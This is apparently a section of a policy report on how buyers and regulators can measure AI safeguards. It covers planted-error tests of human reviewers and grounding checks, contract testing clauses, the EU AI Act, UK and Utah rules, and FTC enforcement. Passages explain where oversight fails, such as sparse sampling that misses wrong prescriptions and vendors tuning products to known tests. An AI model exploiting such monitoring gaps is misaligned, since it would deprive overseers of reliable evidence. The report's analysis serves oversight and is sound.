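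To compare two review teams, the buyer can plant the same errors in both teams' work. The buyer can also compare a review team with a grounding check by expected cost, as long as wages are included. Suppose a clerk catches 60% of errors, wrongly rejects 10% of good drafts and takes two minutes per draft at $30 an hour. For 1,000 drafts at a 5% base rate, the total cost is $5,475, made up of $4,000 for missed errors, $475 for false alarms and $1,000 for wages. That is much less than the $10,000 cost of having no safeguard, but more than twice the cost of check A.

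The bank could also add a clerk to read every draft that check A passes. The errors that check A misses cost the bank $2,000, and the clerk would have to prevent more than half of that loss to cover about $900 in wages and the cost of additional false alarms. Whether the clerk can do this depends on how many of those errors are also hard for people to catch.

### A test in Singapore

The Global AI Assurance Sandbox pairs companies that build or use generative AI with specialist testers. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation launched it in July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) lists SEEK, which runs job sites in Asia and Australasia, and the testing firm AIDX Tech among the latest 13 pairs.

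SEEK's job site JobStreet has a feature that compares a candidate's profile with a job advertisement and explains how well they match. An invented qualification in the explanation could lead someone to apply for an unsuitable job. To test for this, AIDX wrote 100 fictional candidate profiles and 900 reworded versions of them. SEEK combined profiles with real advertisements from April 2026, ran them through a copy of its live system and sent the output to AIDX.

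AIDX split each explanation into claims and calculated the share that the input supported, much as Ragas does. AIDX also used a language model to judge whether the explanations stayed the same when only the wording of a profile changed. People checked a sample of the model's judgments. The firm also tested for bias, harmful content and resistance to malicious instructions.

All of this took AIDX 40 working days and SEEK 4. AIDX spent 15 days preparing the test sets and 10 on analysis and a draft report. Much of the preparation is reusable, so a second round should take less time, but 44 days would still be a lot for a small company. The bank's comparison of two checks is a much narrower job.

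The test is a good model for a buyer in that its cases resembled the system's real work and came from outside the company. But SEEK and AIDX published their methods and lessons without the scores, so other companies can copy the test but can't tell how well the feature did. SEEK was testing a feature it operates, not comparing suppliers, and the test didn't measure what any one safeguard caught. SEEK also ran the system itself, so AIDX had to trust that the output was complete.

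The testers may also have commercial interests. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVF Sandbox Overview* warns participants that a testing firm may use the sandbox to win business, particularly if it has already done a test for free. Such a firm has a reason to please the company it is testing.

### Contract terms that make testing possible

Before signing, when it has the most bargaining power, a buyer should negotiate the right to test. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, has written this right into a standard clause for AI contracts. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as an interim measure, with formal rulemaking to follow. Zava (2026) recommends in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that private buyers borrow the clause's structure, though they may lack the government's bargaining power.

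**Testing and publishing.** Under the clause, the government may run its own automated benchmarks on the system as its users have it, and the vendor must make its best efforts to provide the tools for this. Testing a separate copy of the model wouldn't show how the bank's own configuration performs. Zava's account of the clause doesn't mention a right to publish the results. A private buyer should ask for the right to test and the right to publish, and strike out any DeWitt clause.

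A buyer should also keep its test cases private. An earlier draft of the clause let the government test for truthfulness and safety at any time without disclosing its methods, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026).

Before replacing a model, a vendor must make reasonable efforts under the GSA clause to give the buyer access to the old and new versions at the same time, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The bank could use that time to rerun its test on both versions and compare the results with McNemar's test. The vendor must also report any change that makes the system less truthful or weakens its safeguards within seven days of identifying it, but customers may already have received worse answers by then.

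A vendor that relies on another company's model can promise only to pass on the notice it receives and try to arrange access. The buyer's testing software can disappear too. Zava notes that OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to shut down on November 30, 2026, the same day that Anthropic retired one of its models. A buyer should therefore keep its cases and labels on its own computers.

**Logs.** For AI agents, the clause requires a summary of intermediate actions, the sources the system retrieved, and access by human reviewers, as far as the system records them. A bank comparing safeguards needs more specific records: each draft with its retrieved passages, the check's score and verdict, and the reviewer's decision. The bank can't calculate precision unless the logs include blocked drafts. Zava advises buyers to request sample logs during the trial and see what is missing.

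**Remedies.** A right to test has little force if nothing happens when the product fails. The earlier GSA draft allowed the government to suspend use or end the contract if a vendor fell short of its principles. A bank could instead tie the remedy to a measured result, such as a catch rate of at least 75% on an agreed number of hidden cases. The required rate should allow for chance, because a check with a true catch rate of 80% will catch fewer than 75 of 100 errors in roughly one test in twelve. If the check fails, the vendor could have a fixed time to repair it before the bank may end the contract without a penalty.

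Vendors' standard terms can take such rights away. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the federal clause overrides conflicting terms of service and online agreements. A private contract needs a similar sentence, because otherwise an employee who clicks "I agree" on the vendor's website might accept a ban on benchmarking.

### What public procurement guidance asks for

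Recent guidance increasingly tells public buyers to ask for evidence but often doesn't specify what kind. In the United States, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires agencies to ensure that the AI they buy is fit for purpose and gives consistent results. A second memo, from December 2025, requires agencies to get enough information from vendors to judge whether a language model meets federal principles. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) explains that one of these principles requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) made the second memo's requirements mandatory in its purchasing.

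An agency could receive a long document from a vendor about a model's truthfulness and still need to run its own test to learn what share of errors the grounding check catches in the agency's work.

Legal advice for public bodies in the United Kingdom comes closer to the procedure above. Mondaq's *Procuring Trust* advises buyers to define how they will test accuracy for their own use, agree on what the supplier will measure and report, tell staff when to verify an output, and keep checking for bias and performance after the system goes live. In Australia, Buying for Victoria's *Navigating AI procurement* tells agencies to monitor the reliability of a supplier's AI throughout the contract. It suggests continuous monitoring, validation and human oversight as possible controls, but an agency that accepts human oversight without planted-error results is relying on an untested safeguard.

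Public buyers could save each other work by sharing what they learn. GAO found that the US agencies it reviewed were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, including which contract terms on testing had worked. Officials at four agencies, including the GSA, said their policies didn't require it. Without such records, each agency has to work out contract terms for itself, and a vendor that failed one agency's test can offer the same product to another.

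## What can regulators require and check?

Unlike a buyer, a regulator can set terms for every seller in a market. It can demand evidence about a system's safeguards before anyone uses the system, run its own tests of them, and punish companies for false claims about them. But existing rules on human review mostly require that the reviewer be capable, not that anyone measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

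### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I covers products such as medical devices. The bank's assistant for questions about fees would probably fall outside both, but software that scores loan applicants would fall under Annex III.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the oversight rule, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively". The provider, the company that develops the system, must enable reviewers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Reviewers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

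A reviewer can have all these abilities and still miss most errors, as even the most experienced radiologists did when they saw wrong suggestions about mammograms. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should regulate automation bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it.

Article 14 is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd with a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But a lookalike that fools one may well fool the other, and the article doesn't require anyone to measure what share of false matches the two catch together. EU or national law can also exempt police and border authorities if the requirement seems disproportionate.

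*Article 15* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics it used in the instructions. Article 9 (reproduced in the legal database ETO AGORA) also requires the provider to test the system before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance.

Article 9 arguably covers human review too, because the tests must show that the system meets all the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. A provider that read it this way would set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, then plant errors to see whether they meet it. But the provider chooses the metric, and could instead measure how quickly reviewers find the stop button.

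A provider also can't easily test the reviewers, because they work for its customers. Article 26 requires customers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't require a test of whether those people catch errors. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI, but under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level for any individual. This change may not matter much for catching errors, since wrong advice misled the doctors in Pakistan despite their AI training.

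### Who checks compliance, and from when

For most uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider of biometric systems needs an outside assessor unless it has fully applied official standards. Providers in the other seven categories, which include hiring and credit scoring, assess themselves whether or not any standards exist. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* gives the procedure. The provider verifies its quality management system and design process and examines its technical documentation, so the assessment isn't independent. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other categories after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

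For products such as medical devices, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the existing product laws, which may involve an outside body.

European standards organizations write the standards at the Commission's request, and authorities presume that a company that follows them complies with the law. If the standard on oversight requires a measured catch rate, companies that follow it will have to plant errors for reviewers to find, or do something equivalent. If it only requires records of reviewers' training, authorities could still presume that a company complies when its reviewers catch 14% of errors.

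The standards are late, and the European Union gave this as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026, and will now apply from December 2, 2027. Those for Annex I products will apply from August 2, 2028.

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new copies of an old system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A hiring tool first sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without meeting Article 14. Its maker would have a reason to avoid significant changes, even those that would make errors easier for reviewers to see. Vendors of language-model products often replace the underlying model, so how long these products stay exempt will depend largely on whether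 authorities treat a new model as a significant change.

The delay gives the Commission time to be more specific. It has to issue guidelines on applying the accuracy and oversight rules. By September 2, 2027, it also has to issue guidance with a template for monitoring systems after they go on sale. The Commission could use either document to request catch rates from planted-error tests.

Such rules protect people only if someone classifies the system as risky. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs had classified as high-impact an AI tool that writes notes from recorded patient visits. The department therefore had to outline safety requirements for the tool, such as testing before deployment and human oversight. It hadn't classified chatbots as high-impact, although staff also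 used them for clinical documentation. The department's inspector general found that this created risks for patients and made the chatbots' errors harder to monitor.

### "Meaningful" involvement in the United Kingdom

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". If such a decision uses personal data and has a legal or similarly significant effect, the company must tell the person affected about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rules took effect on February 5, 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*).

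"Meaningful" rules out a reviewer who only clicks "approve". The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is not entirely automated if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" it. A clerk who approves every draft in four seconds has that opportunity, so this test requires only that a reviewer exists.

For everyone else, the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. This requirement still covers what reviewers can do, not how often they succeed. But the government can define by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement, and could use this power to exclude any review that the company has never tested.

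The Act also gives companies an incentive to add human reviewers, because the right to contest applies only to solely automated decisions. If a bank has a clerk review its loan refusals and the clerk's involvement counts as meaningful, rejected applicants lose that right. Appeals can work well even where routine human approval catches few errors, so the bank could replace a stronger safeguard with a weaker one and still comply with the law.

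Many employers don't seem to have reached even the lower standard. The ICO, the data protection regulator, studied how more than 30 of them used automated tools in recruitment. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026) reports that they often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In March 2026, the ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), to help organizations work out whether the rules apply to them.

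### Utah's AI prescriber

In Utah, a company can obtain a temporary exemption from a rule if it accepts supervision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can adjust how a rule applies to a specific AI product for a limited period, but only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. The office stresses that such an agreement is not an endorsement of the technology.

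In October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported that the state had approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

In an earlier pilot, another company's AI system renews existing prescriptions. The agreement for that pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026), runs for 12 months. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class and later review a random sample of about 10%.

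Human review here protects the first patients and, unlike in the EU and UK rules, also produces the evidence for letting the AI work with less supervision. The rule of three gives the strength of that evidence if the physicians find no errors. The last column assumes that they notice only 60% of the errors, like the bank's clerks in earlier examples, so 100 cases with no errors found provide only as much evidence as 60 perfectly reviewed ones.

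| Cases reviewed without finding an error | Error rates ruled out if physicians notice every error | Error rates ruled out if they notice 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, approval before the prescription goes out) | Above about 3% | Above about 5% |
| 250 (Doctronic, one class of drug) | Above about 1.2% | Above about 2% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages together) | Above about 0.6% | Above about 1% |

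After 100 cases without an error, the AI could still be making a mistake with one patient in 33. That error rate would not be acceptable for a blood thinner, but it may be for acne, because Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and most mistakes should be easy to reverse.

The bigger problem is that nobody knows which column of the table applies. If the physician approves all 100 prescriptions, either the AI made no mistakes or the physician missed some. The state could find out by having testers plant wrong prescriptions among the real ones, with software to keep the planted ones from reaching a pharmacy. Even 20 would help, because if the physician caught 18 of them, the true catch rate would probably be between about 70% and 97%. That range is imprecise but enough to rule out automatic approval.

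The regulator also needs to set a rule in advance for when an AI fails a review stage. Suppose one serious error in the first 100 cases would stop the rollout. An AI that makes serious errors in 3% of cases would then pass only about 5% of the time, but one that makes them in 1% of cases would pass about 37% of the time, even if the reviewer caught every serious error.

The later sampling can easily miss every wrong prescription in a given week. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, 10 of them wrong, and a physician reviews a random 10%. In about one week in three, the sample will contain none of the wrong prescriptions. If the physician notices 60% of the errors in the sample, the review will find no errors in more than half of all weeks. Adding up the results over several months makes them more useful, but if the AI is updated in that time, the totals will combine results from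 different versions.

Doctronic's separate count for each class of drug is a good idea that other regulators could copy. If the software makes mistakes only with one class, a combined count could hide them among hundreds of correct renewals.

### Testing products directly

A regulator that tests a product itself doesn't have to trust the company's evidence. In 2026, GAO covertly tested the safeguards of four chatbots through ordinary use. This kind of test needs no permission, and the company can't prepare for it or supply a better version than the public gets.

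A banking regulator could do the same by asking a bank's assistant about charges and comparing the answers with the published fee schedule. If 1.2% of delivered answers were ungrounded, as in the first section's example, about 250 questions would give a 95% chance of getting at least one ungrounded answer. But the regulator wouldn't learn which safeguard had failed, as with any test through an ordinary account.

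To learn that, the regulator needs the right to investigate inside the company. The European Union gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, such powers in July 2026. The office can order a company to preserve data, give access to its AI system and explain how the system works. It can also inspect the company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and appoint independent experts. A company that resists an inspection faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The office also shares the powers in an older EU law on product checks, which lets officials buy products under a cover identity.

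With these powers, an inspector could take a random sample of approved outputs for a blind second review and ask clerks what happens when the queue is long. The company couldn't end the visit, although it can under the voluntary arrangements between AI developers and outside assessors.

The AI Office supervises only systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model remains under its national authority. Some systems from financial institutions are also outside the Office's supervision. The high-risk rules that would justify checking human review don't apply until December 2027. The law calls for adequate staff and funding, but an office with few specialists could inspect only a few companies a year, so most would still depend on their own assessments.

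### Punishing false claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against misleading claims about AI products without a special AI law. Its case against Workado concerned a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado claimed the tool was more than 98% accurate across all types of text from generative AI programs, according to a Federal Register notice (2025). Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025), and the director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau compared this to a coin toss.

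The gap may have arisen because the tool did well on one kind of text while Workado advertised it for every kind. Workado said it had developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC's complaint alleged that the model was effective only on academic writing. A grounding check that its vendor has tested only on short news articles could similarly fail on a hospital's documents.

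The final order settling the case bars Workado from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence and notify eligible customers. The Texas settlement over hospital summaries addressed a similar concern about advertised accuracy.

Requiring sellers to have evidence when they make a claim puts the burden of proof on them. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the product harmed anyone, and a small test can expose a gross exaggeration. On 30 texts, a detector with 98% accuracy would get fewer than 26 right in only about one test in 3,000, while one with 53% accuracy would average 16. Checking a claim of one severe error in 100,000 would take hundreds of thousands of cases, but the regulator could ask to see the company's own cases.

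This power works only on claims specific enough to be false. "An expert reviews every answer" is true even if the expert misses most of the errors. A company that worries about enforcement may also drop the number from its advertising and write "rigorously reviewed" instead. A duty to declare a figure, like the one in Article 15, would prevent this, and a law against false claims would give the company a reason to declare it honestly. No such duty exists yet for human review.

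The agency can also demand information before it has a case. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The subpoenas are not findings of wrongdoing. They could give investigators evidence that no outside tester has seen, but the public may learn little of it unless a case follows.

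### Common tests and reporting formats

Regulators could require every vendor to take the same test or report results in the same format. A common test would keep vendors from ranking their own products first on tests they designed, and would save each buyer from having to design an evaluation from scratch. The EU law takes a step toward this by requiring the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy.

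The most serious objection is that vendors would tune their products to the test. The detector trained on HaluEval scored nearly perfectly, which shows how misleading the results could be. Keeping the cases secret helps, but it helps less with a cloud service, because the vendor's computers receive every case they score. A testing body would therefore need new cases for each round and should limit how often a vendor can retake the test.

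Tests also go out of date. The *RAGTruth* questions, for example, come with much shorter sources than Amazon's check now accepts. A law that named a particular benchmark would be obsolete before most companies had complied, and the delay to the EU's standards shows that official replacements can be slow to arrive. A safer law would specify what companies must report and leave the test cases to a body that can replace them every year.

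A reporting format for grounding checks could require the catch rate, the false alarm rate, the threshold, the base rate, the number of errors in the test, where they came from and who labeled them. A vendor could still choose easy cases, but buyers could see if all the errors were synthetic or if there were only 20 of them. Each company's reviewers, screens and workload differ, so a central body can't run one test of human review for everyone. But it could publish a standard method for planting errors and require companies to report the catch rate, the share of good outputs wrongly rejected, and the number of items each reviewer handled in the busiest hour.

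Small firms would find some of this expensive. The European Union has responded by letting them submit simplified technical documentation and, in many cases, simplify parts of their quality management. A common test could lower their costs. If 50 small vendors each had two experts label 200 cases at five minutes per case, together they would spend about 1,650 hours. A public body could label 1,000 shared cases in about 167 hours and test all 50 products on them. The shared cases wouldn't resemble every customer's documents, so buyers with unusual documents would still need their own test.

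Planted-error tests are harder to share, and a company with three reviewers can't collect hundreds of results quickly. A regulator could let it combine a year's results or join a scheme with similar companies. But the amount of evidence required should depend on how many people the system affects and how badly an error could hurt them, because a firm with ten employees can sell a hiring tool that screens 100,000 applicants.
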